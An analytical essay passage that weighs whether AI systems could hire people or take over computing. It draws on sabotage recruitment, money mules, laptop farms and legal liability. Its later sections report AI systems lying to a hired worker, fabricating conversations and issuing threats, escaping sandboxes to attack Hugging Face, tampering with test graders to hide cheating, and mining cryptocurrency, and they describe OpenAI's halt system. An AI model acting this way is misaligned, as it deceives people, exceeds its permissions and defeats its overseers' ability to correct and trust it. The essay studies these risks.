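Learning the purpose didn't put the men off. After Reeves found out that Wagner was behind the fire, he discussed attacks on a Russian dissident's restaurant and wine shop in Mayfair. He asked Mensah to find someone to carry them out, and Mensah was willing to consider it. Reeves may only have been trying to get the money he thought Earl owed him. Even so, recruits who already know they are committing a crime may sometimes keep cooperating after they discover a purpose their instructor hid.

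Local police first treated the fire as an ordinary arson. According to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Group convicted after Russian-ordered arson attack in London*, counter-terrorism detectives took over once officers learned that another warehouse belonging to the same Ukrainian company had burned in Madrid. They arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the London fire, and found his Wagner messages on his phone. The arrest prevented the Mayfair attacks, for which he had already arranged reconnaissance.

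Neither account mentions anyone who went to the police. Ashton Evans, who bought drugs from Earl, had part of the warehouse's postcode three days before the fire and later agreed a price of £25,000 for an attack in Mayfair. A jury convicted him of failing to report the Mayfair plan. The recruiter's odds calculated above from Milgram's results rely on a guess that one in ten people who refuse would report the recruiter. That guess looks too high for a circle of friends and drug contacts.

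### Money mules

Money mules move criminals' money through their own bank accounts or carry it as cash. Europol, the European Union's police agency, has helped run a yearly operation against them since 2016. The European Banking Federation's *EMMA 7 press release* (2021), *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* report the operation's results for three different years.

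| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests | Arrests per 100 mules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 | 10 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 | 28 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 | 9 |

The table shows that police identified about 20 to 60 mules for every recruiter, and arrested only a small share of the people they identified. The countries and months covered changed from year to year, so the table cannot be used to tell whether the number of mules has grown.

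FCA's *Firms’ use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)*, a review by Britain's financial regulator, found that 25 firms dropped 194,084 customers as money mules between January 2022 and September 2023. The firms reported only 37% of them to the national fraud database, leaving out more than 120,000. Firms told the regulator that criminal intent was hard to establish, according to Central Banking's *UK regulator says firms are under-reporting money mules*.

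*Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research company Ipsos for the British government, describes how people become mules. It uses the FBI's three categories: complicit mules know that the money is criminal, witting mules ignore obvious warning signs, and unwitting mules do not know that anything is wrong. The survey included 99 people who had moved money in 251 episodes. In 80% of these episodes the request came from someone they knew, online or offline. Most involvement lasted less than a month, and about a third of the episodes were one-offs. Trust in the recruiter mattered more than the money, and many mules thought they were doing somebody a favour.

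When a mule hesitated, recruiters moved from persuasion to threats. People got out when a friend or relative confirmed their doubts, when the bank closed their account, or when the recruiter stopped writing. Thirty per cent of the mules in the survey said they had suffered no consequences. The sample was small and not representative. Ipsos made 159 initial contacts to find nine mules for long interviews, and all nine were unwitting, so the interviews can't show how common unwitting mules are.

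People could become money mules innocently, because receiving a payment and passing it on looks harmless. In a poll of 2,233 British adults, only 18% recognised that three examples of money muling were all illegal. In October 2026 Latvian police detained a courier born in 1959 who had collected cash from victims of an investment fraud and taken some of it abroad. He said that a foreign company had hired him and that he had never met his employer, according to Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026).

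Other mules have little choice. The Brussels Times' *Spain arrests dozen suspects in scheme abusing Ukrainian refugee women* describes a gang that brought women from war-damaged parts of Ukraine to Spain, went with them to open bank accounts, and then sent them home. Police identified 55 victims, who investigators said were under the suspects' control. The gang made about €4.75 million, but it needed people on the spot to escort the women, so no one could have run the scheme by message alone.

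### Laptop farms

North Korean IT workers apply for remote jobs in the United States under American identities, and their wages go to a government under heavy sanctions. Employers usually post remote staff a laptop, so the workers need somebody in America to receive it and keep it online, which makes them seem to be logging in from there. American prosecutors call a house full of these machines a laptop farm.

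Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm for North Korean IT workers from her home in Arizona for about three years, after a stranger approached her on LinkedIn. She also filled in identity forms for the workers. Fortune (2025) reports that she charged them $176,850. That was roughly 1% of the approximately $17 million the scheme brought in. She was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison. She seems to have understood the risk, since she once wrote to the workers that she could go to prison for falsifying federal documents.

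Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang ran a more profitable operation. It used at least 80 stolen identities and took in more than $5 million from over 100 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Tom's Hardware's *Two US citizens get combined 16 years in prison* reports that the two men received about $600,000, or 12% of the proceeds. One was sentenced to nine years in prison and the other to seven years and eight months. Two more laptop farm hosts, Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, each got 18 months. Daily Security Review's *Two Americans Jailed for Running North Korean IT Worker Laptop Farms* counts them as the seventh and eighth operators imprisoned in 2026. The Justice Department also announced one set of coordinated raids that searched 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states.

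These cases come closest to Karnofsky's suggestion that AI systems could get people to rent property and servers for them. The hosts kept computers running for absent operators, in some cases for years, and handled employers' paperwork. But the scale is tiny. Investigators took more than 90 laptops from Chapman's home, and at about 50 watts each, it would take some 180,000 such homes to draw as much electricity as the computing equipment at Abilene. The arrangement could also fail, as renting a data centre could, if the other party to the contract noticed something wrong. In 2024 the security company KnowBe4 discovered that it had hired a North Korean when its monitoring flagged the new employee's laptop, and it cut the machine off within half an hour.

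### Insiders and attackers at power, telecoms and data-centre sites

Strangers have occasionally hired people inside network companies, and the best-documented case involves the American telephone company AT&T. From 2012 Muhammad Fahd, a Pakistani man using a false name, wrote to an AT&T call-centre worker on Facebook and offered money for unlocking phones that customers were still paying off. The worker recruited colleagues. When AT&T changed its systems, Fahd paid employees to install malicious software in them. He paid one worker $428,500 over five years, and AT&T put its losses at about $201 million. A court in Seattle sentenced Fahd to 12 years in 2021. He had bought access to AT&T's internal systems from another continent, but he used it only to make money.

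In 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, travelled to Nevada and offered a worker at Tesla's battery factory $1 million to plant malicious software in the company's network. The worker told Tesla, which told the FBI, and then recorded conversations with Kriuchkov for the investigators. The offer was far more than any of the European saboteurs hired online are known to have received.

The people behind the best-known attacks on electricity sites were not working for a distant stranger. Two men cut power to about 15,000 customers in Washington State on Christmas Day 2022 so they could burgle a shop. In 2023 the FBI arrested Brandon Russell, a neo-Nazi leader, and Sarah Clendaniel over a plan to shoot at substations around Baltimore, which they had discussed with an informant. In January 2026 a fire on a cable bridge in Berlin left about 45,000 households without electricity, some for four days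 in freezing weather. A left-wing extremist group claimed responsibility.

At least one person has plotted to bomb a data centre. In 2021 Seth Pendley, a Texan, planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia because he thought it would take down much of the internet. A reader of his posts on a militia website alerted the FBI, and an undercover agent sold him fake explosives. He was sentenced to ten years in prison. Energy sites are also a small part of the Russian campaign, making up about six (7%) of the incidents IISS recorded in the year to September 2026.

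The insider who did the most physical damage may have been at the Doel 4 nuclear reactor in Belgium. In August 2014 somebody drained its turbine's lubricating oil, and the reactor stayed shut until December. Years of investigation did not identify the culprit, so nobody knows whether the motive was a grudge, money or something else.

### How often each motive appears

No dataset covers all three kinds of crime, so the comparison below is rough. It distinguishes people who did not know what a job was for from people who did not know it was a crime.

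| | Sabotage recruits | Money mules | Laptop hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The main motive for nearly all of the 172 | Common, but trust often mattered more | The main motive in the prosecuted cases |
| Conviction or grievance | 26 of 172 (15%), most of whom also took pay | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Threat | No count; seems rare | No overall count; 55 women in the Spanish case | No sign of it |
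| Knew of the crime, not its purpose | Four of the five Leyton men; no overall count | Common, since mules seldom know where the money comes from | Possible at first |
| Did not know it was a crime | Some couriers | All nine interviewees, who were not a representative sample | Possible, hard to prove |

The 15% figure for belief may be too high. ICCT uses Earl's group as an example of "believers", but the judge decided that Earl's motive was "simple and ugly greed" and that his support for Russia might have been role play. The men who set the fire did not know that Russia was involved. A researcher working from news reports can easily mistake a recruit's online boasting for belief.

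A recruit can also be both deceived and malicious. ICCT describes a case in which Russian handlers, after a recruit's arson attempt failed, offered a reward in a white supremacist chat group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house. Anyone who accepted would have known that it was arson and wanted to do harm, but would have been wrong about whom it served. This makes it easier for handlers to find willing people, since they need only a group whose hatred they can exploit.

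About 90% of the perpetrators ICCT studied acted with at least one other person, and friends did much of the recruiting. If the recruiter's first contact can bring in friends, the recruiter needs to persuade only one stranger, and the friends are less likely to report someone they know. But each extra person gives police another phone to search, another face to look for on camera and another person who may talk. In Leyton, the arrest of one man led police to the rest of the group.

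### Jobs that needed trusted people

Recruits paid small sums have burned buildings, sprayed graffiti, photographed sites, carried parcels, moved money and plugged in laptops. Most of these tasks need no training and take a few hours. Some couriers did not know what was in their parcels, according to IISS.

More dangerous plots usually relied on an existing relationship. In the summer of 2024, parcels that Russian military intelligence had rigged to burn caught fire at depots and airport transit areas in Germany, Britain and Poland. Kot's *"Одноразові агенти" та підпали* cites an investigation that found the coordinator, a St Petersburg businessman, had turned to men he had served with in the Soviet navy who now lived in the Baltic states, contacting them remotely. In November 2025 saboteurs blew up part of a railway line in eastern Poland that carries traffic towards Ukraine. Polish authorities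 say that two Ukrainian citizens did it and had worked with Russian intelligence for a long time. A court in Ukraine had already convicted one of them over earlier sabotage.

IISS sorts the people in Russian operations into unskilled recruits, who are by far the largest group, semi-skilled recruits, and intelligence officers. It finds that more of the semi-skilled recruits are using explosives. If handlers can train people by message, or find people who already have the skills, they will have more strangers to use for serious attacks.

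None of the cases involves strangers who built or ran anything large. The laptop hosts came closest, and they needed only a spare room and an internet connection. The evidence for premise 4 is therefore good for damage and small-scale help, but there is very little for the skilled, steady work of keeping a data centre running.

### People who never reach a court

Court records over-represent careless recruits because police catch them more often. Suppose that 100 recruits are careful and 100 are careless, and that police identify 5 of the careful ones and 40 of the careless ones. If all 45 go to court, 40 of the defendants will be careless, although half of all the recruits were careful. People who read only the court cases would think online recruits are clumsier and easier to catch than they are.

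The gap between suspected and solved cases suggests that the record is incomplete. German authorities recorded 320 suspected acts of sabotage in 2025 alone, whereas ICCT's database has 15 incidents in Germany over four years. Some of the 320 may have been accidents or ordinary vandalism, but the authorities rarely found out who was responsible. Cases also enter the record late. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in February 2026, 29 had happened before the summer of 2025 and came to light only afterwards.

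People who ignore a recruiter's message, take an advance and do nothing, or quietly tell the police may also leave no public trace, and leaving them out makes recruitment look easier than it is. The 89 completed attacks out of 110 therefore can't serve as a success rate. The 110 include only plots that got far enough for somebody to record them and trace them to Russia, and nobody knows how many people the handlers had to ask.

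*'Make a Molotov Cocktail'*, an investigation by the journalists' network OCCRP, includes one example of the approach, a conversation between a supposed volunteer and Privet Bot, one of the accounts that later turned out to have instructed Earl. When the reporters showed the transcript to officials from five European security agencies, four recognised the pattern from their own cases.

The people who give the instructions are the least likely to appear in court. British police caught everyone in the chain from Earl down, but whoever was behind the Wagner accounts stayed out of reach, as an AI system giving the same instructions presumably would. The arrests deprived them only of recruits, and they had been looking for more from the start. The day after the Leyton fire, Earl told a contact about a warehouse in the Czech Republic that they wanted burned for 35,000.

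## AI systems observed hiring people and taking over computing resources

The anonymous accounts that recruited Dylan Earl for the Leyton fire presumably had people behind them, but software could send the same messages. AI systems have already advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and arranged payment, though in most of these cases somebody had asked them to, so the AI was a tool. An AI system acts more independently if it decides without prompting to involve a person, goes beyond what its user wanted, or keeps going when the people responsible want it to stop. The clearest cases of this so far involve AI systems taking over computing resources rather than hiring people.

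### From one hired worker to a shop with staff

In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became the evaluation group METR, tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep software out, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle.

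A researcher carried out GPT-4's actions in the browser and suggested TaskRabbit after the model got stuck, although people often retell the test as an AI hiring a human on its own. The model came up with the lie itself, so the test is better evidence of a readiness to deceive than of an ability to recruit. The testers concluded that this version of GPT-4 was not effective at gathering resources or copying itself.

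Companies now sell a similar arrangement. Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, which reports a CNBC article, describes three makers of AI assistants that pass jobs to human contractors when their software can't do them reliably. Wajo uses people to make phone calls and solve CAPTCHAs. Duckbill lets other developers' software send it jobs, which it splits into smaller tasks for its contractors. At Dazzle, a person stepped in after software helping a customer with home repairs began working out whether a glass tabletop would fit a broken window. The people at these firms make judgements as well as carry out tasks. Customers may not realise that a person is involved, whereas GPT-4 deceived a worker into thinking it was human.

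Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), has put AI in charge of shops. In 2025 the company and Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model chose the stock and prices, and Andon Labs staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold metal cubes for less than they cost. The model also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and when a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. In a later phase it offered somebody a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire.

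In 2026 Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and made an AI agent called Luna its manager. According to the company, Luna wrote the job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two people for full-time work. Some applicants did not realise at first that the interviewer was software. The two employees have contracts with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Luna can pick staff and tell them what to do only because Andon Labs signed the lease, supplied the money and agreed to be the employer, and the company could remove Luna at any time.

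### RentAHuman's first three weeks

RentAHuman is a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. Alex Liteplo, a software engineer, built it in a day and a half and launched it with Patricia Tani on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. People list their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent can search these profiles, post a job, choose an applicant and pay. By September the site was adding an 18% commission to the client's bill, according to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*.

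*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) provides the best evidence about what agents do there. Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded the 303 publicly visible job postings on 20 February. One posting can ask for hundreds of people, and together these offered 12,049 places. The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the postings paid less than $10. Over 90% of the jobs could be done remotely, although the site advertises people's physical presence.

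The site gives each posting an identifier that depends on how the poster logged in. Of the 303 postings, 204 came through the ordinary web page, 52 through the site's API (an interface for other programs), and 47 through the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside services). Mehta and Deshkumar call the last two channels programmatic. Together they account for 99 postings, or 32.7%.

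A "programmatic" job may still have been a person's idea, since a person can write a short script that posts jobs through the API or tell an assistant exactly what to post. Automated posting can also go uncounted, because software that operates a web browser looks like an ordinary web user. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore describe 32.7% as a lower bound on automated posting. It isn't a bound on how many jobs an AI thought of by itself, which could be far fewer or none.

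They looked for further signs of automation and found three:

- Programmatic postings came in bursts. About 42% followed another within a minute, compared with 17% of web postings, and one account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds.
- Some accounts reused nearly the same title again and again.
- Some postings told workers to send their results straight to a program. One group gave an address that on any computer refers to that same computer, so a worker who used it would have reached nothing.

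The three traces are good evidence that software posted the job, but they don't show whose idea the job was, because a person running a careless script would leave all three.

The individual cases also don't clearly show an AI deciding by itself to hire someone. An agent named Clawdia asked for someone to stand at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 7:30 in the evening with a cold Pepsi. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that a human had reviewed the request. But the request, as quoted in Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), begins "My human David needs someone to meet him". David was the agent's user, and the drink was for him. Another account wrote "I need a body" and offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, which its owner could just as easily have wanted. The most likely case of an unprompted decision is an account, apparently belonging to a coding assistant, that posted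 seven software and design tasks, possibly without the programmer knowing.

### What the abusive postings asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar each read all 303 postings separately and then agreed on which ones were abusive. They sorted these into six classes.

| Class | Postings | Median price | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as someone else |
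| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to check its hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Getting round login checks | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a paid link |

The $25 median covers postings of every kind, although the paper's abstract presents it as the price of abuse. The classes also vary widely in seriousness. Seven of the twelve reconnaissance postings came from one automated system and were for phone calls like the one to the library. Another posting was for finding a named person in San Francisco and approaching them. The impersonation jobs resemble the work that North Korea's IT workers do under stolen identities, except that here the employer advertised openly.

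Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 postings, or 17.2%. They looked for signs such as requests to create accounts or move the conversation to another app, and many places at a low price. All but one of the flagged postings counted as abusive. But the six classes in the table add up to only 35, and Mehta and Deshkumar don't explain the difference, so the true share of abuse could be anywhere from about 11% to 17%. They wrote the rules after labelling the same postings, so the single false alarm is weak evidence of how well the rules would work on new ones. They accept that a careful poster could avoid the rules by rewording.

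Even the higher figure is not unusual. Earlier studies of Freelancer.com, where people hire people, found that about 30% of the jobs involved abuse. Demand for fake accounts and false identities is older than AI agents, and RentAHuman mainly made it easier to automate. More than half of the postings date from the site's launch week, and the share posted programmatically fell to 24% afterwards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, warns against generalising from this study until somebody repeats it on other platforms and at other times.

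### Trying to get hired

The median posting drew 29 applications, but employers had filled only about 300 of the 12,049 places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters take the work without paying. One of the two researchers applied for a job that required following an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot as proof, and never heard back. Of the 37 postings marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded. This fits their suspicion, but those posters may instead have given up and closed the listing.

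Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, offered himself for hire in February and earned nothing. One job he was offered, delivering flowers to Anthropic, turned out to be publicity for an AI start-up. In October iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) summarised an investigation by the Spanish newspaper El País, which found that 87% of 779 listings were labelled as coming from a human. The label is weak evidence, because in February 300 of the 303 postings had it, including every one posted programmatically. But none of the four workers El País interviewed had been hired by an AI, and the site's founder said that people post most of the jobs.

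RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within weeks of its launch. Clubic saw a count of more than 800,000 in September, and the site's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, listed 787,000 profiles in December, so growth seems to have stopped. Clubic points out that the counter doesn't show how many of these people have ever been paid. Liteplo's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user per month. The home page now suggests sending someone to inspect a storefront or collect a package, errands that a human customer might want just as much as an AI.

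This supports premise 4 in one respect, because anyone with a little money, including an AI system, could find applicants for a small, lawful-looking errand within hours. Such a site also changes the earlier calculation, which weighed a recruiter's chance of finding a recruit against the chance of being reported. Applicants come to the recruiter, and a posting that asks for a photograph of a building gives them nothing to report.

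### Who is guilty when software gives the orders

Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, asks who would be responsible if an AI agent organised a crime through people hired online. He relies mainly on English law. Under the innocent-agent rule, someone who commits a crime unknowingly is not guilty, and whoever arranged it is responsible instead. In an old English case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, which she handed to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife.

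The rule works as long as someone further up the chain is guilty, but in Krook's first scenario nobody is. A user tells an agent to make a lot of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to register the company and run its meetings. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, the workers may not know they are taking part in one, and the law does not treat software as a person who can be guilty.

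In Krook's second scenario, the user is anonymous. Nobody can tell whether the agent followed instructions, and the hired workers may be the only people the police can identify. Krook expects that this would tempt the authorities to find a way to blame the workers. In the third scenario, a user instructs a team of agents to commit a crime, and each agent hires people who know only their own part. The user is guilty if the police can find him, but the chain between his request and any one act may be too long to prove.

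Krook also discusses a case that is legally fairly simple because the user is plainly a criminal. He cites an attack that Anthropic described in November 2025, in which Chinese hackers used Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a few. The hackers chose to attack, though Claude did most of the work.

Being hired by an AI would give workers little legal protection. English courts can convict the person who carries out a crime even when they cannot convict whoever gave the order, so the men who set the Leyton fire would have been just as guilty if the Wagner accounts had been chatbots. A worker who avoids asking questions may also be guilty, because deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge.

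Krook's scenarios probably overstate the gap in liability. He finds no liability in nine of 20 combinations of scenario and party, but in five of those nine the party is the AI system itself. A user who discovered the pyramid scheme and kept the money would also be committing an offence from then on. In another respect the scenarios probably understate the gap. Krook suggests that a user who asks for one crime is liable for a worse one if the user foresaw it as possible, but he relies on a 1985 judgment that the Supreme Court set aside in *R v Jogee* in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence of intention, so a user whose agent went further than asked would be harder to convict than he suggests.

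### Encouragement and pressure

An AI system can also influence people without paying them. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, a young man with a mental illness, told a chatbot companion he had created in the app Replika that he was an assassin and planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot said it was impressed and later assured him that he could do it. Police arrested him on Christmas Day with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle (Krook says Buckingham Palace). According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of why Chail acted.

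A human who had sent those messages would probably have been guilty too, since English courts accept very slight encouragement as enough. But the plan was Chail's, and the chatbot seems to have agreed with whatever he told it. That makes it dangerous for someone already planning violence to talk to, but it is different from a system that picks a target and then looks for a person to carry out the attack.

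Krook gives another example that is closer to an AI pursuing its own aim. In February 2026 an AI agent offered code to a software project, and the programmer in charge rejected it. The agent then published an article attacking him, which he took as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, but he still did not accept it. The agent had nothing to offer him and no way to hurt him except through the article.

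### Three groups who might be made to pay

Krook argues against punishing AI agents themselves. If a court banned one copy, its user could open a new chat, and banning the whole model would also punish every other user's copy. He instead proposes new liability for workers, users and developers.

Workers would have to take reasonable care when software hires them, and might be strictly liable (liable even without guilty intent) for well-known risks. This would catch some people who prefer not to ask, but it would also convict people whom the innocent-agent rule exists to protect. Workers on RentAHuman could rarely tell what had hired them.

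To hold users responsible for their agents, Krook borrows from Britain's Animals Act, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal responsible for the harm it does if it escapes. He admits the idea would work best when the user already knew the agent was dangerous. He also proposes making it a crime to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, though he notes this could burden researchers who do so to find flaws.

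Developers would be strictly liable for society-wide harm, as chemical companies are for serious pollution. Courts could also infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, an approach from Australian law, rather than from the thinking of one executive. Strict liability would give developers a strong reason to test their products. The objection is that no developer yet knows how to prevent every misuse, and the makers of open-weight models cannot withdraw them after release. If only the largest firms could afford insurance against this liability, AI development might also become more concentrated.

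A contract can settle some of this without new law. According to Clubic, RentAHuman's terms make the client responsible for what an agent does and for paying the workers it hires, so an unpaid worker has someone to sue if the client is real and can be found. In JURIST's commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, an Iranian lawyer doubts that this is enough when an agent can split one goal among hundreds of strangers. Each of them might record one ordinary fact about a person's day, and only the agent and its user would know that the facts were being combined to stalk that person.

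### Agents that used computers without permission

The incidents involving compute are better evidence of AI systems exceeding their instructions. Krook cites a report by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, whose agent began mining cryptocurrency during training. The researchers wrote that nobody had asked for this and that the task didn't require it. Krook describes it as hacking a server, but the agent mainly diverted chips that Alibaba had already given it for training. A firewall detected the unusual traffic. The incident is the most direct example so far of an AI system turning compute into money, although nothing suggests that the agent had a plan for the money.

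The largest incident happened at OpenAI in July 2026, while the company was testing its agents' hacking ability. The agents escaped their sandboxes, which OpenAI describes as isolated virtual computers that carry out a model's actions, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the agents also worked from a cloud machine that an unrelated customer had left open to anyone on the internet.

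According to OpenAI, five agents then built on the others' work and ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed test settings and fetched private code that graded the test. Fast Company Middle East's *We finally know more about OpenAI’s rogue-agent incident* reports that the agents had already cheated on the test and were trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could hide the cheating.

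The agents had no apparent interest in owning computers. They took what helped with a short task, and that task involved hacking, so the incident may exaggerate how often agents would do this in ordinary work. But it is also a warning that a system doesn't need ambitions of its own to break into its developer's machines if something as minor as a test score gives it a reason to. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed everything.

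According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, an internal OpenAI research model got through a gap in its internet restrictions in September and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system caught it and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff were unsure whether it should have, and it continued for about two and a half hours until somebody shut it down.

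### OpenAI's halt system

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping such runs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system gives an identity number to every research job that uses a model's output. Whenever a job asks a model for output, the servers running the model check with Control Room that the number is still valid, and refuse if a monitoring system or a researcher has cancelled it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the rest of the job's program may keep running, but without the model it can do nothing new that needs intelligence.

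The switch is in the model servers, where the agent has least influence. Researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs, and an agent might tamper with it, whereas the servers use a few central pieces of software. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the servers refuse all requests if Control Room fails. An agent therefore could not escape the check by crashing Control Room.

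A job stops within 35 seconds of the decision to cancel it. In September, most of the two and a half hours passed after the alert, while nobody had settled what to do. A faster way to cancel jobs would not have shortened that delay unless the rules also said who should use it. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system and no figures on how often the company has used it.

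The switch is one of several changes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and tests its barriers by having its strongest models continually try to break out. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. This is modest evidence against premise 5 when the holder is an AI system, because the owner noticed, stopped the work and accepted a delay, though only after the agents had attacked another company.

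### What it would take to keep the machines

Controlling a computer for months is much harder than running commands on it. OpenAI's agents could act on machines elsewhere, but the model behind them ran on OpenAI's own chips, so shutting it off would have stopped them all at once. To keep running, an agent would have had to copy the model's parameters to outside hardware, and there is no report that any of them did. It would then have had to keep paying for the hardware or hide from the hardware's owner.

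Payment would usually require a person. According to the JURIST commentary, RentAHuman handles payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers, and it would offer the commentator no jobs because he had signed up from Iran. Banks and landlords make similar checks on whoever opens an account or signs a lease. Cryptocurrency avoids some of these checks, but only 13 of the 303 postings in the February study were priced in it. Karnofsky's scenario of AI systems renting servers through human helpers therefore depends on people who will sign the contracts in their own names.

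The money would also rent little compute. If an AI system earned $20,000 a month, as much as RentAHuman claimed after two weeks, and rented H100s at $3 an hour each, a chip would cost about $2,200 a month. The system could afford nine, roughly one standard server, while Abilene has the capacity of about a million H100s. One server is enough to run a capable open-weight model, so an AI system could persist on a small scale, but with far less compute than the argument about concentration of power is concerned with.

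Some people have tried to build systems like that on purpose. Krook cites Spore.fun, an experiment with agents that have their own cryptocurrency wallets and can create more agents. The agents run in a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The owner could still switch the machine off, and would have little reason to keep it running once the payments stopped.

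The known incidents also come mostly from companies monitoring their own systems. OpenAI's halt system cannot reach a model that runs on somebody else's server, and a person who sets up an open-weight agent at home may have no monitoring. If such an agent had been paying its own bills for months, there would probably be no public record of it.

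## Forecasts of when AI infrastructure could run without human workers

An AI agent that pays for its own server still needs people to repair the server and keep the power station running. Those people can refuse to work, as Berlin's power workers did in 1920. How long they can do so matters for premise 4, that people or machines can do the remaining work, and premise 5, that nobody stops the holder in time.

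A walkout hurts the owner only if the site fails before the owner can replace the people who left. British miners lost the strike they began in 1984 partly because stockpiled coal let the power stations run for months without them. Automation could weaken a walkout in two ways. Robots that do repairs would let a site run longer without staff, and software that tells untrained people what to do would let the owner replace staff sooner.

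### The people a data centre needs

According to *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, a post by an Oracle executive (Pitcock, 2026), a large AI site employs technicians, guards, engineers who maintain the electrical and cooling systems, and people who order and receive parts. DatacenterDynamics, a trade news site, found at least 35 openings for technicians at Abilene, and several more for night technicians. Abilene also needs people to run its gas turbines.

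Estimates of permanent staff at the Abilene data centre differ thirtyfold. In January 2025 Gizmodo's *OpenAI's $100 Billion Stargate Data Center in Texas* reported that project documents included a promise of at least 57 full-time jobs. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that the developer, Crusoe, expected more than 100. By September Oracle (2025) was promising nearly 1,700 across the campus and a possible expansion nearby. The 57 was a minimum, and Oracle had an interest in giving a large number because jobs help win over local residents.

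Oracle's figure of 1,700 jobs is still plausible. Epoch AI projects 1.2 gigawatts for Abilene, and the expansion would add 0.6, which makes about one worker per megawatt. JLARC, the audit body of Virginia's legislature, found in 2024 that a typical data centre building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. At that rate, the state's 63 million square feet of data centres would have some 12,600 workers, or 2.5 per megawatt. *Primary documents*, an online summary of the same JLARC report, gives 4,400 direct jobs, or 0.9 per megawatt, perhaps because the model behind that number counts contractors under other industries. On these figures, it takes between one and three thousand people to run a gigawatt site.

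Some of the people AI infrastructure depends on do not work at the data centres. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, finds that hyperscalers employ mostly engineers, who can work remotely or from headquarters. The chip supply chain needs far more people than the data centres do. TSMC has more than 80,000 employees and ASML more than 40,000, not counting their suppliers.

Construction workers have a different kind of leverage, since their refusal to work would stop growth but leave existing machines running. More than 8,000 have worked at Abilene, by Pitcock's count. They are scarce enough that Meta is spending $115 million on free skilled-trades training with a guaranteed job at the end (Axios, *Meta launches $115 million data center job guarantee*, 2026). But they don't stay long. Quartz (2026) cites research on western boomtowns where the whole construction workforce turned over once or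 twice a year. People who leave that often can easily quit a job they dislike but have little time to organise a strike.

### Jobs that machines already do

Software already makes many of the minute-to-minute decisions in this system. Google has let an AI system adjust the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018, though engineers can take back control. Every few seconds, grid operators' software signals power plants to raise or lower their output. In advanced chip factories, vehicles on overhead rails carry silicon wafers between machines.

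| Part of the system | What software or machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Adjust pumps, fans and chillers | Repair leaks and broken equipment |
| Electricity grid | Balance supply and demand | Repair lines; restart the grid after a blackout |
| Chip factory | Move wafers and process them | Fix and tune the machines |
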